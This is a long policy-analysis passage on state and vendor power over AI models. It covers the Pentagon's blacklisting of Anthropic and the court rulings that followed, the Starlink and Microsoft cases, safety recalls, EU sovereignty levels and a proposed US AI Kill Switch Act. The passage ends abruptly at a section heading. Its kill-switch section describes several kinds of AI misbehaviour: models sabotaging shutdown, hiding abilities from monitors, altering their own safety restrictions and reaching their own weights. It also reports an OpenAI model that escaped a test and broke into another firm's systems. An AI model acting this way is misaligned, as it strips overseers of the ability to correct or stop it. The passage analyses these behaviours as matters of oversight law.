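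Testing is the obvious protection against hidden bias. The military tests each new version with prompts that imitate real work, and compares its answers with those of people and other models. Michael's memorandum did not explain why these tests would fail to expose a hidden bias. They could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, but that is true of any company's model, so it is a reason to test all of them more rigorously.

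The government singled out Anthropic because it did not trust the company. At a hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, cited a "very real prospect of new red lines" and Anthropic's increasingly hostile posture, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The concern has some logic, since a buyer who cannot fully inspect a product has to rely on the seller's intentions, and a seller who has already refused two uses may refuse a third. But Anthropic had been open about its restrictions from the start, and if the Pentagon distrusts suppliers for disclosing such limits, they will disclose fewer of them.

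### The ruling in California

Hegseth's two designations went to different courts because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review one of them. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on the other on 27 August 2026, together with Anthropic's challenge to the wider bans.

The case before Lin depended on a 2010 law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. Lin held that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She also found that the Pentagon had not shown that it considered any milder measure, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

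Most of the attention went to Lin's finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for about two years and praised the product. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and in his memorandum Michael counted the company's dealings with the press against it. The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin thought the government undercut this answer by arguing that Anthropic might secretly change the model. If Anthropic might do so regardless of what the contract allowed, signing Hegseth's terms would not have removed the danger.

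The ruling struck down the designation under the 2010 law, the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. It did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. The district court stressed that the military was free to choose its AI vendor, which Anthropic had never disputed.

### "Manipulate" and "deny" in the D.C. Circuit

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines a supply-chain risk more broadly, as the risk that any person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation.

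Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took the key words in a plain dictionary sense. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes the definitions. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". The argument then runs roughly as follows:

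1. Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves by training it, so it manipulates the product.
2. A model shaped to respect Anthropic's limits may decline to do something the military wants, which denies the military a function.
3. The definition does not mention a bad motive for either act.
4. So Anthropic can be a supply-chain risk even if it means well.

The majority readily accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It answered the point about the missing kill switch by considering future versions, since the Pentagon could not use AI systems that stayed "trapped in amber".

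Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. This makes better sense as a description of a model refusing a task than as a return to the kill switch claim that the government had abandoned in California. The effect on a soldier halfway through a task is much the same whether the model refuses to continue or has been switched off.

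Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" in light of the neighbouring terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it refers to intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had put its restrictions in a contract, where the Pentagon could read them. The legislative history supports her reading. According to Anthropic's brief, the Senate report on the bill gave as examples Kaspersky, a Russian software company with alleged links to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Kevin Frazier, 2026) likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

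The text offers some support for the majority's position, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and a company can extract data without wishing anyone harm.

But under the majority's reading, every AI company and almost every software vendor is manipulating and denying. All AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with nerve agents, and almost every software licence forbids something. The Secretary may then choose which of these companies to treat as a threat. Henderson pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

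Under another limit in the law, the Secretary may exclude a supplier only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Pentagon could have ended its own contract with Anthropic and let its contractors keep using Claude. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude, which would have been slow and expensive. If speed and convenience are enough to justify an exclusion, the limit will seldom prevent one. Henderson's reading seems better for that reason, though a Pentagon worried about future models may well want Congress to adopt a broader definition.

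Both courts can be right about the statutes, because the wording differs, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. They disagree more about motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for campaigning for AI regulation. It also held that the lack of advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic later made its case and Hegseth rejected it on 3 June.

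In practice, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and its contractors' military work, while civilian agencies can use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse expected the full court to agree to rehear the case, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

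### Starlink and Unit 8200

Anthropic never stopped a military operation, but two other American companies have limited what an army could do with services they ran themselves.

SpaceX operates Starlink, the satellite internet network that Ukraine's forces came to depend on after Russia's 2022 invasion, and can decide area by area where the terminals work. In September 2022, Ukraine wanted coverage near Crimea so that unmanned boats could attack the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but corrected this after publication because Starlink had not been active there. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink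 to control drones.

A more serious allegation came in July 2025, when Reuters reported that Musk had ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that troops lost communications as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If it is true, it is the clearest example of what the Pentagon says it fears. The refusal over Crimea did not take away any coverage that Ukraine's commanders already had, but it still meant that a private citizen decided whether a US ally could carry out a particular attack. The Pentagon later signed its own contract for Starlink services in Ukraine, which gave an elected government more say over the terms.

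In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's files, and found support for parts of the report. On 25 September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services but left the Israeli military's other contracts in place.

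Microsoft's restriction was narrow and responded to a documented breach, which is about the best that can be expected of a vendor's intervention. It may still have achieved little, because the *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere soon after the first story appeared, so the surveillance could continue with another supplier. Microsoft learned what was happening from journalists, and a vendor whose model runs on a classified network is unlikely to get even that much warning.

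Both cases show that the Pentagon has reason to worry about American companies. Musk and managers at Microsoft each decided that a military customer should not use their product in a certain way, and they could enforce the decision because the customer depended on a live service. Before it accused Anthropic of seeking a veto, the Pentagon had already avoided that dependence by having Claude installed as a static model.

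### Recall without a vendor

The arrangement that prevents a vendor from vetoing military uses also prevents it from carrying out a safety recall. Suppose Anthropic discovered that one version of Claude sometimes misreads map coordinates. It could move its hosted customers to an older version, but it could only warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement for testing. The military's faulty copy would stay in use until someone there stopped it.

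The vendor may nonetheless be the first to notice such a fault. If it affects one request in 10,000, a military unit that makes 200 such requests a day would see an error about once every 50 days, and might well blame the operator. A vendor serving 10 million similar requests a day to civilians would have about 1,000 errors to examine after one day. The military version of Claude differs from the public one, so the comparison won't always hold, but related models are likely to share some faults. Other faults will appear only in military work, which Anthropic cannot see.

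The vendor may discover a fault, but only the Pentagon can stop the model, so the duty has to be split between them. The vendor should have to report any serious fault it finds in a related model and say which military versions may share it, which would require no access to classified systems. The Pentagon should have to stop the model. To do that, it needs a list of where every copy is running, staff who read the risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and a fallback that units have practised using. Its contractors and cloud providers install the model, so they would probably have to carry out the order to remove it.

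A remote switch would let the vendor act faster in an emergency, but it would restore the power that the Pentagon fears, and an enemy could steal it. Anthropic would also have to decide whether to use the switch without knowing if a faulty model was drafting supply forms or helping to direct air defences, where switching it off might kill more people than leaving it on. Requiring the customer to approve each update avoids some of these problems, but the customer can then delay an important update.

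If the military controls recall, a commander who relies on a model in the middle of a campaign has strong reasons to keep it running. Tesla took 18 months to recall its driving software, with far less at stake than in a battle. The people most at risk from an error, including civilians in the target area, cannot complain about a fault they don't know about. The decision to recall a model should therefore belong to a testing or safety office outside the unit that uses it, with authority to restrict the model to harmless work while engineers investigate.

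Anthropic's refusal over autonomous weapons is also easier to defend when a vendor cannot recall its model. O'Brien and colleagues advise limiting a model's role from the start where no fallback is good enough, and that advice applies here too. A vendor that cannot withdraw a model after delivery has to raise its doubts before delivery. The Pentagon can fairly reply that elected governments, not suppliers, answer for how a country fights. It may overrule a supplier's warning, but it still needs to receive it, and after what happened to Anthropic, the next supplier may not disclose its doubts about a model's reliability.

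## Why states object to foreign control of their AI

When the Pentagon disliked a vendor's terms, it already had its own copy of the model and could expel the vendor from its supply chain. A foreign health ministry that uses a hosted American model has no copy to fall back on and little power over the company or the government behind it. That weakness is the starting point for *digital sovereignty*, a state's ability to keep its essential digital systems running under its own law and decisions. The argument runs:

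1. Essential services in a country depend on an AI model that a foreign company controls.
2. A foreign government can force the company to stop serving that country.
3. The country has no vote on the decision and no dependable way to appeal against it.
4. The foreign government can therefore win concessions just by threatening a cut-off.
5. So the country should not accept the dependence.

Europe's dependence on foreign cloud computing is well documented. According to the explanatory text of the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. There is less evidence that essential services depend on any particular AI model. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026)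 reports that before the June order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water. But they used it to scan their systems for weaknesses, so their services continued when they lost access. A government planning ten years ahead may still want to act before its hospitals depend on a model more directly.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that a government can stop a model that foreigners are using. Microsoft's suspension of Nayara's email showed that the EU has similar power, so Indians can object to EU control as easily as the French can object to US control. Nayara went to court and Adobe obtained a licence, but customers cannot count on either remedy.

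Even if the first four statements are true, the conclusion follows only if the country also has an alternative whose drawbacks would be smaller than the risk. Most of the disagreement is about whether it has one.

### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account of how such threats work. Farrell and Newman argue that large networks tend to develop hubs, a few points through which much of the traffic passes. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. It can then collect information passing through the hub (the *panopticon effect*) or cut others off from the network (the *chokepoint effect*). Farrell and Newman were replying to earlier scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had expected global networks to make countries depend on one another,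 leaving little room for coercion.

They compared the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments with the internet. In the payments system, the United States and its allies could both collect information and cut states off, as long as they agreed with one another. On the internet, Washington could make American companies hand over information without any ally's consent, but it had no institutions for demanding that other states be cut off. The order of June 2026 suggests this has changed for hosted AI models, since the Commerce Department used export law to close two of them to foreigners without asking American allies.

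The theory applies less well to AI models than to payment systems, because users don't all need the same model. A bank has to use the messaging network that other banks use, but a hospital can summarise its records with a model that no other hospital uses. The strength of the chokepoint therefore depends on how much worse a country's best available replacement would be than the model it might lose.

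A state's dependence on foreign AI can matter even if its access is never cut off. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defined the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A minister negotiating over tariffs might concede a point because the country's tax offices run on the other side's software, even if nobody mentions it. Such influence would be almost impossible to document, so it is easy to exaggerate or deny.

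States have reason to worry about foreign companies as well as foreign governments. SpaceX, for example, refused Ukraine Starlink coverage near Crimea without needing an order from Washington. Weymouth (2025) argues in *Digital disintegration* that governments are moving to contain technology firms' power over infrastructure because the existing international order was built to discipline states rather than companies.

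### Cutting off a service and obtaining its data

In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, presented new proposals and said one aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. At the same press conference she criticised the CLOUD Act, which lets the US government make a provider hand over data it holds abroad. Chavez points out that she was combining two American powers. Sanctions and export controls can stop a service, while the CLOUD Act and foreign-intelligence laws can force the provider to hand over customers' stored data as the service keeps running. The first power corresponds closely to what Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint, and the second to what they call the panopticon.

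Protecting a state's data may not protect its access to the service. If a ministry encrypts its files and keeps the only key, a provider under an American order can hand over only scrambled text, but it can still close the account. Encryption also works better for storage than for AI, because a model usually needs unencrypted text to answer a question. Chavez expects hardware that processes data in a sealed area to help, though he does not consider it a complete answer yet. A static copy of the model on the ministry's own machines, with no connection to the vendor, would protect against both disclosure and shutdown, though the vendor could refuse to supply the next version.

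### The G7 summit in Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, three days after the order against Anthropic. President Emmanuel Macron of France said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who attended as a guest, said in a speech published by the Indian Prime Minister's Office that "democratic nations should have access to such AI models" so that they could protect their critical information infrastructure.

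Both men were asking for access to American models rather than independence from them. At the opening dinner, delegates and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", either countries or companies, from the ban, according to diplomats quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that Macron led further talks with leaders and AI executives on the last day. The joint statement, as described in techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), asked officials to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, while the access scheme remained under discussion. Commerce lifted its order against Anthropic two weeks later, which removed the immediate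 need for an exemption but did not give any country or company a right to one.

Other governments spoke more about alternatives. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters before the summit that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Chan (2026) adds in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that Canada had already announced a plan to help middle-sized powers develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. The European Commission's complaint was partly about status. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*).

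Governments find it easier to object to dependence on foreign AI than to pay to end it. Bertuzzi found that European governments disagreed widely on how much to spend. In February, the Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty* (2026) described some European experts as wanting to break with American companies, while most of the EU's national governments pointed to the lack of local alternatives. Macron and Modi have also continued to seek foreign investment. Stan (2026), in *Macron and Modi court tech CEOs in AI infrastructure race*, reports that Macron persuaded Japan's SoftBank to invest €75 billion in French data centres and that Modi secured $48 billion from Amazon. Indian authorities can physically reach a data centre in India, but if Amazon runs it, the company must still obey American law.

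### The EU's four assurance levels

The Commission published its technology sovereignty package on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic, so the package was not a response to it. Its main measure for AI and cloud services is the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. National governments would have to assess the risks in their public services and decide which services need protection from foreign control. Cloud providers, including those that offer AI, could qualify at one of four levels. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria. At every level the provider must be established in the EU and its infrastructure must be there too, although at level 1 a public body can ask for a different location. The levels differ mainly as follows:

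| Level | Providers under foreign control | Staff | Foreign software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, unless a law at home makes them report software flaws to their government before anyone is known to have exploited them | Technical support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | No special limit |
| 2 | Allowed if they also prove that foreign control cannot interrupt the service, reach customers' data or make them apply foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not accept | In the EU; citizens if the customer requires it | Allowed with blocks on disruptive remote features, audits of security-relevant code and a plan for replacing it |
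| 3 | Barred, unless the Commission formally allows an exception; the level 2 proofs then apply | EU citizens in the EU | As at level 2 |
| 4 | Barred | EU citizens in the EU | Allowed only if no foreign state or company has effective control over its development and maintenance |

An American vendor would struggle to reach level 2 because, as Chavez notes, American sanctions override any contract, so the vendor cannot truthfully promise to ignore them. American cloud companies already sell "sovereign" services meant to reduce this worry. EU residents operate Amazon's, and Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop serving them. Chavez thinks such arrangements can slow a cut-off and make it harder to hide, but cannot prevent it. The vendor's best chance would be to give up the technical ability to interrupt the service,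 as Anthropic did with its military models.

The criteria would also affect safety recalls. From level 2 upwards, the provider must block any remote feature in foreign software that could materially disrupt a system, and the annex makes no exception for a vendor that has found a dangerous fault. The European provider could still switch the model off itself, but a recall would need a rule requiring it to act on the vendor's warning, and the criteria contain no such rule.

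The level 4 test covers passive control, since effective control includes the power to influence a component's technical development, security fixes and long-term survival. If a model counts as a software component, a European company could not reach level 4 just by installing an American model on its own machines and waiting for the next release. It would need to be able to maintain the model without the original developer.

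None of this is law yet. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on the text as equals. They can still change the levels. In July Chavez described the rules as still being written. The proposal had a mixed reception, and a column published by Euronews (2026) accused the Commission of "intrusive market engineering" in its plan to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

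### Whether Washington would use the power

In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's “Kill Switch” Fears*, Reiners (2026) argues that the fears are overblown. He describes the June order as a hasty response to the reported bypass, made with the only tool officials had. A White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive means, such as tariffs, than telling its most profitable companies to turn customers away. Washington also knows that buyers may leave for good. In 2025 it relaxed limits on selling Nvidia chips to China for fear of handing the market to Huawei. Macron similarly warned in Evian that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light.

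This is a good reason not to expect a cut-off of all Europe, but it applies less to a narrow one. Microsoft lost very little revenue when the International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost his email. Dropping a single ministry would cost a vendor about as little, and threatening to do so would cost even less. Users can also be cut off unintentionally. The June order cut off European users even though, on Reiners's own account, nobody meant to coerce them, and a hospital that loses its model by accident is still left without it.

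Reiners wants the United States to guarantee access. He reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, made this his first request when he went to Washington to sign up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for AI. Viola did not get the guarantee. A government that never meant to cut off access should find it fairly easy to promise not to, so the refusal is some evidence that Washington values the option. It may also just show that officials dislike limiting their future choices.

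### American parts in European services

Chavez accepts that the danger is real but doubts that European ownership removes it. "The switch follows American inputs", he writes, and a European cloud company may rely on American chips, software, models, updates and support. Europe could spend years and billions of euros replacing American cloud companies while Washington kept control of the inputs their European replacements use. The Commission's own text supports his point about chips, because the annex excludes hardware from the criteria.

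But these inputs don't all fail at the same speed. If Washington banned all further supply, a German company's static copy of an American model would keep running long after the vendor's hosted service had stopped. European ownership combined with a local copy therefore replaces active control over the running system with passive control over future supply. That is very useful to a hospital, but less useful to a cyber-defence agency that needs each new model as it appears. It would be of little use to anyone if future chips needed regular licences from the United States.

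Chavez concedes that ownership rules are among the few tools Europe can use without American cooperation. He would prefer that Washington bind itself to rules on when it may cut off an ally, but his own examples show how fragile such commitments are. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The United States went further in its assurances about GPS, the satellite navigation system. It stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it undertook to build its future satellites without the ability to do so. Europe still built its own system, Galileo. It had started before the United States made its strongest commitment, and Chavez concludes that assurances need to come early.

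### Helberg's "trap"

In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, argues against a United Nations proposal that every country should have an "irreducible minimum" of its own computers, data and models. If forty governments each pay for a national champion, he argues, those companies will all copy last year's breakthrough for markets too small to support even one of them, and they will stay a generation behind American companies. He calls the result "synchronized mediocrity". His model for a better policy is the US approach to 5G, the mobile network standard. The United States had no company making the core equipment, so it bought from trusted allies and concentrated on the cloud services and software that run over the network.

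Decode39 summed up this approach as "trusted interdependence". Helberg is probably right about duplication, at least for small countries, and a joint European or Canadian-European effort would reduce the waste without eliminating it. But his 5G example weakens his case. The United States bought from *trusted allies*, which shows it cared which governments stood behind its suppliers. Europeans want to make the same judgement about their AI, and in June they were shut out along with everyone else. Reiners complains that Helberg never addresses why Europe wants sovereignty.

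The importance of having the newest model depends on the task. A slightly older model can probably summarise patient records well enough, but a power company using last year's model may be in real danger if its attackers have the newest one. Helberg's warning deserves the most weight in cases like the power company's.

The US State Department also reportedly told diplomats, in a cable of 18 February 2026, to oppose other countries' data sovereignty rules, which it called a threat to AI and cloud services (Görgen, 2026, *How Trump's Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty*). The US would have less reason to campaign against these rules if it believed they hurt only the countries that adopted them, although American companies would lose sales either way.

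### The Norwegian test of a Chinese bus

If remote control by a foreign company is unacceptable in principle, that should hold for Chinese products as well as American ones. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. Its engineers put the bus inside a mountain, isolated from outside signals, together with a three-year-old bus from VDL, a Dutch company.

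Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach each of its buses over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and run diagnostics. This access included the system that controls the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The other bus tested, made by VDL, could not receive remote updates. Neither bus's cameras were connected to the internet, so the test found no way for them to send pictures abroad.

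Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus or planned to, and its published account does not describe anyone stopping a bus by remote command. Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said the communications unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates need the operator's approval. This is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the power supply, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right.

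The comparison between the two buses is also weak evidence about China. One bus was new and the other was three years old, and Sustainable Bus notes that newer European models, including one from Mercedes, also take remote updates. The maker's nationality matters because it affects which government can give the maker orders. Yutong stores its European vehicle data in Frankfurt on Amazon's servers, so in principle the Chinese government could pressure Yutong and the US government could pressure Amazon.

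People worry about Yutong because it could stop a bus and Beijing could order it to. The same reasons apply to an American company's hosted model, which the company could shut off and Washington could order it to. It would be inconsistent to demand proof of past misuse in one case but not the other. One could still judge that Washington is less likely than Beijing to abuse its position, or that American courts offer more protection, but this is a judgement about probability, and the events of June 2026 gave Europeans grounds to revise it.

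The bus is safer to depend on than a hosted AI model in one respect. Ruter found the bus easy to isolate because its critical functions had only one route to the outside world. Bus-News' *Ruter examines cybersecurity risks in Chinese electric buses* explains that removing the SIM card cuts the connection. Ruter also planned to delay incoming signals so that it could inspect updates before they reached the bus. An isolated bus misses updates until Ruter lets them through, but it still carries passengers, whereas a hospital that disconnected itself from a hosted model could no longer use the model.

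### Domestic models, several suppliers or open weights

A country can try to avoid this dependence by building its own models. It can still have them recalled, because the vendor is subject to its courts and regulators. This gives the home government control over recalls, which its ministries have more reason to welcome than people who distrust that government.

Avoiding foreign-controlled AI can leave a state with less capable systems. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that the new EU rules could push public bodies towards certified providers that "cannot support serious AI workloads". A weaker model can itself be unsafe if it misses a diagnosis that the foreign one would have caught. A government that has spent billions on a domestic AI developer may also be slow to order a recall of its model. DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024) adds that national programmes centred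 on sovereignty may undermine joint governance of AI, making its risks harder to reduce. Twenty countries with separate models would need twenty competent testing bodies, or an agreement to share what they find.

Using several suppliers costs less. The customer keeps a leading foreign model and pays to test and maintain a second one. But suppliers under one government can all vanish together. Suppose that in any year each vendor has a 2% chance of failing for its own reasons, and each government has a 1% chance of ordering its vendors to stop. If failures in the same year always overlap, the customer's chance of losing everything would be:

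| Suppliers | Yearly chance of having no model |
|---|---|
| One American vendor | 3.0% |
| Two American vendors | 1.0% |
| One American and one French vendor | 0.09% |

A second American vendor protects the customer against almost any loss of access except one ordered by the US government. A French vendor helps with such orders too, provided that it doesn't run on an American cloud and that the French and US governments act independently. Using two vendors compromises safety less than the other options, since each vendor can still recall its own model while the customer switches to the other. But a customer that one vendor has cut off for misuse can switch just as easily.

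Open weights give the most complete protection from a cut-off, and if a ministry runs them on offline computers, its questions never reach the developer. The Commission's proposal leans this way. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) describes its "open source first" principle for public purchasing.

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Reiners describes Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as comparable in performance to American models and much cheaper to run, and fears that Europeans will find them irresistible just as they have begun to take the risks of Chinese technology seriously. On the hardest tasks, though, the best American models are still some months ahead. But Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) points out that to spread, Chinese models need only be useful and available, and cites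 experts who think Washington's erratic export controls are weakening its sales pitch.

Unlike a connected Chinese bus, a downloaded Chinese model is not something Beijing can stop remotely, though it could prevent the developer from publishing the next one. The remaining risk is what training put into the model, such as slanted answers on political subjects or a hidden tendency to write insecure code. The ministry can test for these, but nobody can fully inspect a large model, and the same doubt led the Pentagon to distrust Claude.

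The safety risk depends on whether a state uses existing open weights or publishes new ones. A hospital that installs a model millions of people have already downloaded gives attackers nothing new. But no vendor can withdraw a faulty version, so the country has to organise its own recalls, as the Pentagon must for its copies of Claude. If a government pays for a new frontier model and releases its weights so that no foreigner can switch it off, it also makes the model available to anyone who would misuse it, and it cannot withdraw the weights later.

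A country can get much of the benefit without that risk by using the best hosted model from day to day and keeping an existing open model as a fallback. If staff have practised with the fallback, a cut-off would make the hospital's work slower and somewhat worse but wouldn't close it, so a foreign government's threat to cut off access is much weaker. A fallback isn't enough for cyber-defence agencies and others that need the most capable model, so they still have to bargain for access.

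## Rules for keeping, sharing and using a shutdown power

A country that must bargain for access to foreign models would be in a stronger position if the vendor's government had already agreed on when it may switch those models off. Lawmakers have so far written only parts of such an agreement. Five questions help compare these parts: who must keep the ability to stop a model, what conditions allow its use, who decides to use it, how narrow the measure must be, and who can appeal.

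The table applies these questions to a bill in the US Congress, an article of the EU's AI Act that does not yet apply, and a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | AI Act, Article 20 (EU) | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must keep the ability? | Large companies that host models | Nobody expressly | Developers of very expensive models |
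| What allows its use? | An incident that has already happened | Reason to think that a system breaks the Act | The developer's own judgement, or a court order |
| Who decides? | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The provider first | The developer, or a court |
| How narrow must it be? | "Proportionate" | Whatever is "appropriate" | The bill required only the ability to shut down fully |
| Who can appeal? | The company, while the order stays in force | The article sets out no appeal | The developer, in court |

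### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. They cited two recent events in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026): an OpenAI model had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems, and the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their bill would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) an emergency power designed for AI.

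The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company if it offers a model to others through a hosted service or a similar channel, if developing the model took computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A publisher that only releases open weights would probably not be covered, but a cloud company that earned enough from hosting those weights might be.

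The revenue test could also exclude the newest models. Fable 5 was three days old when Commerce acted, so Anthropic had earned nothing from it in 2025. If "such technology" in the bill means one particular model, a vendor would not have these duties during the months when people know least about the model's dangers. DHS could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which the bill would require within 90 days of becoming law and every year afterwards.

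Within the same 90 days, DHS would have to require these companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. It would also have to *consider* requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this range a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which echoes the proposal by O'Brien and colleagues. But the duty to consider milder measures is weak, because DHS could still decide not to require them.

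DHS could order a company to act after any of four kinds of incident:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
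- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind requires harm, but DHS must always first determine that the incident *has occurred*. Suppose a vendor discovers that its model will give a working pathogen design to anyone who phrases the request cleverly. DHS would struggle to fit this into any of the four categories, because the model hides nothing, it follows its user's instructions, and nobody has died. Yet early withdrawal matters most for this kind of danger. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 probably would not have qualified either, though the sponsors used it to argue for the bill.

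Before issuing an order, DHS would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. After receiving the order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users as far as practicable how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would check compliance by audit, inspection or similar means, and report the incident and the order to Congress.

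The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Keeping the order in force is reasonable, because otherwise a dangerous model could run while the company challenged the order. Denying a request because DHS did not answer is harder to justify, since the bill sets no end date for an order and a model could stay off just because officials never reviewed it.

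A company that broke the rules could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violated the emergency provisions. A company that earned $500 million a year from a model would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would be nearly 15 times its daily income. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, the same fine would be only about 15% of daily income, so it could afford to defy an order for some time. DHS could then refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the scheme would still rely on private companies' cooperation, since their staff would have to carry out the shutdown.

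### Whether the OpenAI incident would count

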